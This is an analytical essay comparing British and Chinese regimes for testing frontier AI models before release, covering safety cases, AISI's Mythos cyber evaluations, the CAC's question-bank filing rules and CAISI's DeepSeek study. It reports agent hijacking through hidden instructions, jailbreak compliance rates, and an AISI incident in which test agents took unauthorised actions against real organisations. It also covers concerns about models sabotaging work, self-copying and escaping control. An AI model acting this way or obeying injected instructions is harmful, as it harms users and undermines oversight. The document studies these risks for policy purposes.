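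In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an inability argument about cyber misuse, meaning an argument that a system isn't capable enough to cause the harm. They found numerical confidence hard to establish, though the attempt exposed weak points in the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had a panel of language models propose probabilities and revise them over several rounds, much as human experts do in a Delphi survey. Such a panel may give the same answer every time and still be wrong, especially if the models were trained on similar data.

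Other work has moved from inability claims to safeguard claims. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that pays a red team to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then feeds the result into a model of how many would-be attackers would give up. This would quantify the assumption behind the sixty hours in the nerve-agent example. The weak part is the estimate of attackers' patience, for which there is very little data.

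Lee and colleagues have since catalogued the types of claim, argument and evidence in AI safety cases and built reusable patterns from them. One pattern covers a system whose task has no agreed right answers, where the developer can argue only that the system is no worse than what it replaces. They tried the approach on a government tool for evaluating tenders, which is very different from a frontier model.

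Most published safety research still has few numbers of this kind. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) audited eight papers and found almost no quantified statements of the remaining risk. In a separate pilot of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its main claim. Navaie coded the pilot alone, and ten papers are too few to describe a whole field. Companies' own risk reports also tend to state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic called the risk that one of its models would sabotage its users' work "very low, but not completely negligible".

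### The Nimrod warning

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The most probable cause was fuel leaking onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the aircraft, the defence company QinetiQ had advised on it, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had been the best chance to find the aircraft's dangerous design, and that the people who prepared it had wasted that chance. They assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, so the work became form-filling. Roughly 40 per cent of the hazards they listed were still "open" when they presented the work as finished.

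AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A company that has already set a launch date wants its safety case to succeed, and its staff choose the tests. The belief that a new model is safe because the last one caused no disaster resembles the reasoning about the Nimrod, and the Code's exemption for models similar to a "safe reference model" gives that belief some official support. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will mostly notice evidence that it is, and should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

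Defenders of safety cases have a few answers. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping them but making them shorter, having people who know the system write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to remind authors to look for risks. Listing defeaters partly answers Leveson, since it makes the author write down how the argument could be wrong. Goemans and colleagues add that developers who release a model after testing it already rely on such an argument, and that an unwritten argument is harder to criticise.

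That last point is persuasive only if somebody outside the company criticises the safety case. The Nimrod safety case went through an adviser and a ministry, and neither stopped it. A reviewer who depends on the author for money or access may be no better than no reviewer, so AISI's position is important.

### What AISI does

The AI Security Institute said in mid-2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The Treasury announced a package in October that included £120 million for the institute, according to Ingham (2026), *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models by April. Narayan described its role, which does not include approving models, as building evidence to inform government decisions.

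AISI has never claimed that it could certify AI systems as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes its view that evaluations cannot provide "confident assurances that a particular system is 'safe'". Evaluations can find a danger, but a model that passes may still be dangerous in ways nobody tested.

Developers give AISI access voluntarily. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, MPs reported in 2024 that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, despite an agreement at the 2023 international AI summit in Britain. AISI now has earlier and deeper access to many leading models, and for some tests it can turn off filters that ordinary users cannot.

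AISI publishes research papers, a report on trends, summaries of selected evaluations, and Inspect, its free software for running tests. Under a policy from 2024, it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, and it removes commercial secrets and security-sensitive material from the results it releases. Readers can usually see a model's average score, but not the questions it answered or the full report sent to the developer.

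In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an *Incident Report* on an embarrassing failure of its own. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. It found no resulting harm, admitted that it had failed to revisit its precautions as models improved, and planned an outside review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The disclosure is good evidence of candour, though AISI and METR were still discussing what the review would cover.

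### Testing Mythos

AISI's best-known evaluation is of Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking model that alarmed Washington in April 2026. The first part used capture-the-flag challenges at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model had completed an expert challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

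A challenge like this tests one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI also used a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model attacks from start to finish. The range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Newer version, May 2026 |
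|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", a corporate network | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system | Not completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

The May figures come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In April, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps on the first range.

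Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the two versions were equally good at "The Last Ones", chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the newer one about one time in five. The exact rate hardly matters for a safety claim, though, because a single success refutes the claim that the model cannot complete the attack.

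The "Cooling Tower" result shows how quickly a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability can become outdated. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers that led to the range's industrial systems, so AISI warned readers not to conclude that it was bad at attacking those systems. A month later, a newer version completed the range. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

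The tests could also overstate the danger. The ranges lacked human defenders and some of the usual security software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one. The tests could understate the danger too, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July that lower-budget tests can understate cyber risk.

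For the strongest models, these results largely undermine the 2024 template's top claim. A developer could not plausibly argue that a model with Mythos Preview's scores would fail to help a beginner, so it would have to make a safeguard case or restrict access, as Anthropic did.

### Is there a British law on frontier AI?

Britain had no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. In an earlier response to MPs, the government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models and a legal basis for AISI, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. No bill followed. Narayan said in April that Britain should regulate most AI where people use it, which means a medical regulator deals with medical AI and a financial regulator deals with AI in banks.

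The summer's incidents changed the government's tone. On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen, and that secondary legislation would set out the detail after consultation with industry.

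Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as much broader, giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Smith is right, a cyber security bill could give Britain the power to compel testing. However, days before Narayan's speech, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on which risks the rules should cover.

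*Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the British framework. Among other things, the framework lacks legal powers to get access to models, independent checks on safety claims, safety evidence before release, and any power to stop a release. The report also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Closing the gaps and imposing this duty would bring AI much closer to the offshore system, in which the company has to make its case and the regulator can refuse it.

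### Experts without powers

The HSE can trust its inspectors' judgement partly because an operator cannot ignore it. AISI's experts may be just as good, but they depend on the companies they assess for access. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. AISI's staff know that a developer that dislikes their findings could offer less access next time.

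The leading developers cooperate voluntarily because they get free, skilled testing and a clean result helps their reputation. AISI has found weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI then listed in their own documents, which suggests that its staff are not lenient. But a voluntary system works worst with companies that are careless about safety. They have the least reason to cooperate, even though the public most needs their systems tested.

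The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds made a harsher criticism in the Commons in May, saying that AISI's work before release had not prevented xAI's chatbot, Grok, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. This is a stronger argument about AISI's powers than about its expertise, because AISI could not have ordered xAI to change Grok, however carefully it had tested the chatbot.

One answer would be to make AISI a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes this, arguing that AISI would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. Companies might well show less to an inspector who could fine them. But the HSE has combined technical expertise with enforcement for decades, which suggests that the worry is exaggerated. Britain could also give legal powers to a separate regulator and keep AISI as its adviser. Companies would then have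 to provide access whether or not they trusted AISI.

Legal powers would not make British testers fully independent of the US. The leading developers are mostly American, and the US export controls of June 2026 applied to British testers too. A British statute could bind a company that wants British customers, but it could not override an American order against exporting a model. In October the British government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

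### Where Britain departs from its own tradition

Jasanoff's account of Britain best fits AISI's people and relationships. AISI negotiates in private, relies on trust, and advises more than it commands. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Jasanoff thinks British experts need a record of this kind of public service. British safety law also matches her description of a country that prefers negotiated reasons to formal rules, because it sets general duties that take judgement to apply.

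The evidence AISI produces fits the British tradition poorly. Success rates, step counts and doubling times look more like the numerical proof that Jasanoff associates with American agencies. Many of AISI's senior staff built their reputations at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their authority comes from technical skill. British officials waited for cases of harm over BSE, but AISI reported on Mythos Preview's capabilities within weeks of the model's announcement, before anyone had recorded a serious attack with it.

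British safety regulation uses numerical limits as well as expert judgement. The Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as about the most a worker should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Below those limits, operators must still do whatever is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, and deciding what that includes takes judgement.

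Britain does not legally require AI developers to write safety cases, which is harder to explain with the theory that new regulators copy the forms of proof their country already trusts. On that theory, Britain should have been the first to require them, because it had the legal model and AISI had researchers who knew how to adapt it. The nearest legal equivalent is the model report in Europe's Code. Those who govern AI in Britain have kept the country's habit of consulting experts, but they lack the HSE's power to reject a bad safety case.

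State capacity explains AISI's work better. The institute runs its own tests because it has skilled staff and access to models. Industrial interest may explain why it has no powers. Successive governments have wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and a voluntary system places little burden on them. The October amendment is some evidence against that view, because ministers proposed it while promoting AI as a source of growth. But Parliament had not yet passed it, and most of the detail was still to come.

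## What do Chinese authorities test before a public launch?

Unlike Britain's skilled testers, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can stop a release, and it uses that power mainly to control what chatbots say. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it has to check the model against an official list of 31 risks, submit the results and let officials question the model. Most of the list concerns illegal, offensive or politically unacceptable content. Chinese institutions have also written a good deal about AI that could help people make weapons or escape human control, but the published test rules contain no pass mark for either danger.

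### From self-assessment to a filing number

The main binding rules for chatbots in China are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other national authorities issued in 2023. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), they cover services for the public but not internal research. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Officials have interpreted this category broadly enough to include any ordinary chatbot.

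The company has to file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the algorithm filing is largely a formality (*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*). The provincial filing is much harder. For it, the company submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and a report on its own safety tests.

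A company may run the tests itself or hire an outside firm. If it runs them itself, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person who checked that the service is lawful must all sign the report. This requirement comes from *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), usually known as TC260-003, the first detailed test rules from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity.

Officials then test the model themselves, using accounts that the company sets up for them. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Some of the lawyers believed the CAC had outsourced this work to other agencies, and they disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or just forwarded the files to Beijing. An employee of a company in Hangzhou described its audit to the Financial Times in July 2024, in an article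 quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. A CAC team came to the office and did the audit in the conference room. The company failed, and because the reason "wasn't very clear", its staff asked other companies what to change. It passed on the second attempt, after several months.

Once the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approves a service, it adds the service to a national list and issues a number, which the company must display. An app that only calls a model already on the list goes through a simpler registration with the local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Full filings had totalled 302 at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*,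 and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted about 50 full filings a month in the first ten months of 2026. It publishes only the successful ones, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again.

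Foreign companies face the same process. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices, reached American users in October 2024 but received approval in China only in July 2026. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reported that Apple would work with China's Baidu and Alibaba. The 2024 test rules required any service built on someone else's model to use one the authorities had already accepted, which may explain why Apple needed local partners. Trade disputes may also explain some of the delay.

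Supervision continues after the launch. The Chengdu company must repeat its self-assessment after an important update and employ enough people to monitor the service. The CAC also keeps in touch with AI companies, much as it does with other online platforms. In one three-month period, authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025).

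### Is a filing a licence?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concluded that regulators had made registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. His description is closer to what happens to chatbots, whose developers have to hand over test accounts and wait months for an answer. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, has written that many AI companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Her account fits the lighter registration of apps built on accepted models. It is also closer to the wording of the law, because the Interim Measures borrow their filing procedure from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days of starting its service.

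The lawyers were not surprised that practice differed from the written rules. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one of them told Bit Wise.

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) also treats the Chinese filing as approval before launch. It compares the filing with a British register, where central government departments publish long descriptions of the algorithms they use without needing a regulator's approval. In China, companies give detailed information to the state, but the public sees little more than the developer's name and the algorithm's purpose. Pi and colleagues also found that some local governments pay companies for completing the process. Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for each registered algorithm, so officials there have a reason to want filings to succeed.

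### The numbers a model has to reach

TC260-003 was a technical document from a committee. In April 2025 a national standard followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November and is better known as GB/T 45654-2025. Both contain the same list of 31 risks, in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information
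- nine kinds of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief, sex or health
- five commercial offences, such as copyright infringement and unfair competition
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation or privacy
- two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate or useless, in sensitive services such as medicine and automatic control

The company writes its own test questions. It needs at least 2,000 to test whether the model produces risky content, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It should revise all of them at least once a month. The numbers in the table are the same in both documents.

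| What the company checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% free of them |
| The model's answers to risky questions | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of them |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
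| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

People and software check the 1,000 answers separately, and each check must find at least 90 per cent of them acceptable. The model can therefore give up to 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. Both documents define the model's output as what it produces before further processing, so the 90 per cent mark applies to the model without its external filters. The company also needs those filters, including a list of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates every week.

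Together, the two limits on refusals stop a cautious company from passing by training its chatbot to refuse anything about politics. The 500 questions that the model should answer must include at least 20 on each of 13 subjects. Nine of these subjects concern China, including its political system, history, customs and heroic martyrs. A chatbot that passes might explain how the National People's Congress works but decline to discuss whether China should have competing parties. The Financial Times found that most Chinese chatbots refused to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

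Under the national standard, the questions must now cover every language the chatbot supports and every kind of content it produces, including images and video. Developers must look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and the standard adds rules for models that run on phones. Under the 2024 rules, companies had to suspend a user who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day, but they may now choose the number. The standard also drops the rule about three signatures.

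### How much of the test is about politics?

Only three of the 31 risks are plainly about the political order: subversion, damage to national security or the national image, and threats to national unity and social stability. But they are in the group that requires the most questions. A company must write at least 50 questions on subversion, but only 20 on harm to people's physical or mental health.

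The real process seems to be more political and more demanding than it appears in the documents. People familiar with it told the Wall Street Journal in July 2024 that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test for safe answers, at least ten times the written minimum, according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials' own tests also concentrate on content.

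Some of the other listed risks involve physical harm, including promoting terrorism and endangering somebody's health. A request for help with a nerve agent could come under either, but neither document names weapons of mass destruction as a risk to test. The closest is an instruction to companies in the general provisions of the 2024 rules, available in English in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. This instruction has no question bank or pass mark, and the national standard omits it.

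The nerve-agent model's 99 per cent refusal rate would exceed the 95 per cent mark if the 1,000 dangerous requests in the report had come from the company's bank of questions to refuse. The report's other two findings would not count. A company does not have to measure whether its model could help a chemist once somebody has removed the protections, or how many hours a skilled team needs to get past them. The standard does require monitoring for malicious inputs, but inspectors mainly check that the company has a system for this and keeps records.

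### Frontier risk in Chinese documents

Chinese work on catastrophic risk has developed mostly outside the filing process, in documents with less legal force.

| Document | Status | Weapons and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Nothing specific |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025 | Binding | General language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| TC260-003 (2024) | Technical guidance that companies follow when they file | One sentence of warning |
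| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended national standard, also used for filing | Nothing specific |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Describes both dangers but sets no pass marks |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Voluntary | Thresholds and tests |

The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended. The main text of the new standard includes the 90 per cent mark for answers, but the limits on refusals and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix "for reference". These distinctions matter less than they might because the CAC can refuse to accept a filing. Still, in a note to its English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it unclear how far authorities could enforce the more stringent measures in such a competitive industry.

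China's national computer emergency response centre led the work on *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which was published in September 2025 with the CAC's backing. The dangers it describes include the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI escaping human control. It proposes grading risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Officials could use the framework to argue for stricter tests, but it contains no test that a company must pass.

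The state-supported Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, went further in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The framework defines a yellow line, at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards and control access, and a red line, at which it should suspend development or release. This is much closer to the risk tiers in the EU's Code than to the CAC's question banks. The laboratory then tested leading models for skills such as hacking, deceiving people and copying themselves. None crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Models have advanced a great deal since July 2025, so these results do not show how risky current ones are.

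Other state-linked institutions also test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs a series of safety benchmarks. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing laboratories and universities and deals with foreign AI safety institutes. Unlike AISI, the association has no single staff or budget. Neither it nor the academy decides whether a chatbot may launch.

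Officials have also prepared for emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes guidelines for responding to generative AI incidents, which appeared in draft in December 2024 and in a new version in September 2025. It also discusses a risk report that referred to British and EU frameworks and was concerned with the "success rate for non-professionals in generating complete attack code", which is very nearly the question in the British safety case template.

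According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, said on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover models before release, which the Interim Measures do not. But the State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, so the promise of faster legislation is weak evidence that a law is close.

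The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay did not change what the company in Chengdu has to test, but officials and scholars can now raise the subject more safely, and they may cite the essay when they ask for money or new rules.

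### Who influences the rules?

Officials appear to have written these standards with companies and academics. Of the 41 organisations that drafted GB/T 45654-2025, 23 are companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei. Most of the rest are universities, research institutes and technical agencies, including one that belongs to the police ministry. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has written widely on regulating algorithms, helped to draft both the 2024 document and the national standard.

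In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) and *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Sheehan traces earlier rules to their sources. By his account, scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies put forward ideas, and the Party's ideology and the bureaucracy determine which ones survive. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long article about food-delivery riders whose apps gave them impossible deadlines. The public was outraged, and the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms included protection for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Researchers at the technology company Tencent had promoted the term "deep synthesis", which is more neutral than "deepfake", and the 2023 rules on synthetic media use it.

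The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required companies to ensure that training data and generated content were true and accurate, which no chatbot developer could do. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version, issued three months later, required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted research that does not reach the public.

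Companies still get some of what they want. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing of large models and reduce companies' costs. Some officials feared that too much control would leave China behind, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Semafor summarised. But this influence has a clear limit, because although an engineer on a standards committee can argue that a pass mark is too high, no one there can safely propose taking criticism of the Party off the list.

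### For and against fixed tests

A fixed test is clear, because a small company can read the standard and learn how many questions to write, how many answers to check and how many failures are allowed. The EU's Code, by contrast, leaves the acceptance criteria to the developer. Fixed tests are also repeatable, because two teams using the same questions, model and marking rules should get similar scores. And they are easy to enforce, since an official can reject a model that scores 87 per cent without arguing about tolerable risk. The limit on refusing harmless questions is a good idea for any country, because a chatbot can be safe by refusing everything, but then nobody can use it.

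The test becomes much less clear when officials start asking their own unpublished questions. The Hangzhou company could check itself against the written rules but still had to guess why it had failed. Results are also harder to repeat because the political line changes. Monitoring staff have to keep up with national policy, and keyword lists change every week, so the same answer from the same model could be acceptable in March and a violation in April.

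The tests also face technical objections. The score treats all failures alike, so a rude remark about somebody's home province counts as much as a working recipe for a poison. An official can learn very little about rare, severe harm from an average of 90 per cent, however statistically precise it is. The company also writes the questions. Under the national standard, it should use a bank of risky questions to improve its model and then test the model again. The standard does not require it to keep those questions out of the final assessment, so a model could be trained on the same questions used to assess it.

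Some prominent Chinese engineers want more flexible tests. In *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究*, 李, 齐 and 方 call for assessments that change as risks develop and vary by use. They try out their framework on AI that assists doctors, asking, among other things, how far staff have come to rely on the system without anyone approving it. The third author is Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for helping to build the system that blocks foreign websites in China, so the demand for flexibility comes from people close to the state as well as from its critics. But flexible tests would leave more to officials' judgement, which companies already complain is hard to predict.

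The CAC's process begins only when a company wants to serve the public, so both kinds of test would miss an accident during development, as the EU's act may also do. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights. A published model still has its training to refuse, but without the keyword filters and monitoring staff, and anyone with the right skills can train the refusals away.

### Is there a Chinese civic epistemology?

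As defined for other countries, a civic epistemology belongs to a political community and not only to its government. That definition is hard to apply to China, where the public cannot see the test results, no court has to weigh them, and people who reject the official account of an event may not be able to say so. Outsiders can observe how officials and invited experts treat evidence, but silence from everyone else could mean agreement, indifference or caution.

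In *From Local Experiments to National Policy* (2008), the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann describes a distinctive Chinese way of producing knowledge for policy, which he calls "experimentation under hierarchy". Local governments try out a measure, and central leaders then choose which results to turn into national policy. Officials treat success at a pilot site as proof that a policy works, but it can be poor proof. In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), Shaoda Wang and David Yang found that more than 80 per cent of the pilots they studied took place in localities that were better off than average, and that ambitious local politicians put in extra resources that the rest of the country could not match.

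AI regulation partly fits Heilmann's account. The 2023 rules are "interim", provincial offices work in different ways, and practice changes before the written law does. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists separate measures, from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to services that imitate human companions in 2026. But the CAC did not try out the filing system in one province first, and it is hard to imagine Beijing letting a city experiment with looser political censorship. Heilmann's account is better at explaining how the rules are revised than why they take the form of question banks.

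A simpler explanation is that the internet regulator got the job. Keyword lists, monitoring staff, suspended accounts and security assessments were used to control online content before chatbots existed. This fits the prediction that new AI rules copy older forms of proof, but these rules copied the forms used by one agency. If the ministry responsible for industrial safety had taken charge, companies might be writing something closer to a safety case. The Shanghai laboratory's red lines also show that Chinese experts who study catastrophic risk use much the same methods as their British and European colleagues.

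The rival explanations fit the Chinese case reasonably well. Limited capacity helps explain why companies do most of the testing. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and might reserve the full procedure for high-risk models. Fear of threats to political stability explains the choice of test questions. The role of industrial interest is harder to judge. China imposes months of testing on its own leading companies, which counts against that explanation, but it also blocks Western chatbots, so those companies face little foreign competition at home.

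Official certification does not always persuade the Chinese public that a product is safe. In 2009 the agriculture ministry certified two strains of genetically modified, insect-resistant rice as safe after years of expert review. Many people did not believe it, and the government did not let farmers grow the rice commercially. *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food* (Cui and Shoemaker, 2018) reports a survey of about 2,000 people across China, in which 47 per cent had a negative view of such food and almost 14 per cent thought it was a form of bioterrorism aimed at their country. Chatbots have had an easier reception so far, although their users have less information than the opponents of the rice did. Users can look up a chatbot's filing number, but not what officials asked it or how it answered.

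## Does evidence accepted in one country persuade another?

DeepSeek had completed the Chinese filing process before its chatbot became famous abroad in January 2025. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the service collected and whether it stored that data on servers in China. The two companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days later the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, which in effect blocked the chatbot. In September CAISI published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models insecure, censored and behind their American rivals.

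The three authorities hardly disagreed about evidence, because each asked a different question. The Garante wanted to know where personal data went, which it could not have learned from a Chinese score for illegal content. Its order also did not cover DeepSeek's weights, so anyone in Italy could still download a model and run it without sending data to China. The Chinese and American tests overlap more, but they score political answers in opposite ways.

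### CAISI's case against DeepSeek

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared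 with 8 per cent for the American models.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced all this as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". A foreign official could reasonably wonder whether an agency under him would have published the opposite result. The comparison also covered only two American developers, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* pointed out that it omitted xAI's Grok. One headline finding, that an American model cost 35 per cent less for similar performance, does not concern safety.

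Some evidence counts against the suspicion of bias. CAISI (2026) reported in May that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to advertise American products would probably have left that out.

### The same answer, opposite marks

CAISI also measured how often the models repeated what it considered inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, though the rates were fairly low. V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

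The questions came from a set that Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes as "politically sensitive". Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported that by July 2025 the State and Commerce departments were already putting standard questions to Chinese models in both languages to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's line. That month, Trump's AI Action Plan told Commerce to test Chinese models "for alignment with CCP talking points and censorship", as quoted in Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 25*. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) had already faulted DeepSeek for a model that manipulates information "pursuant to Chinese law".

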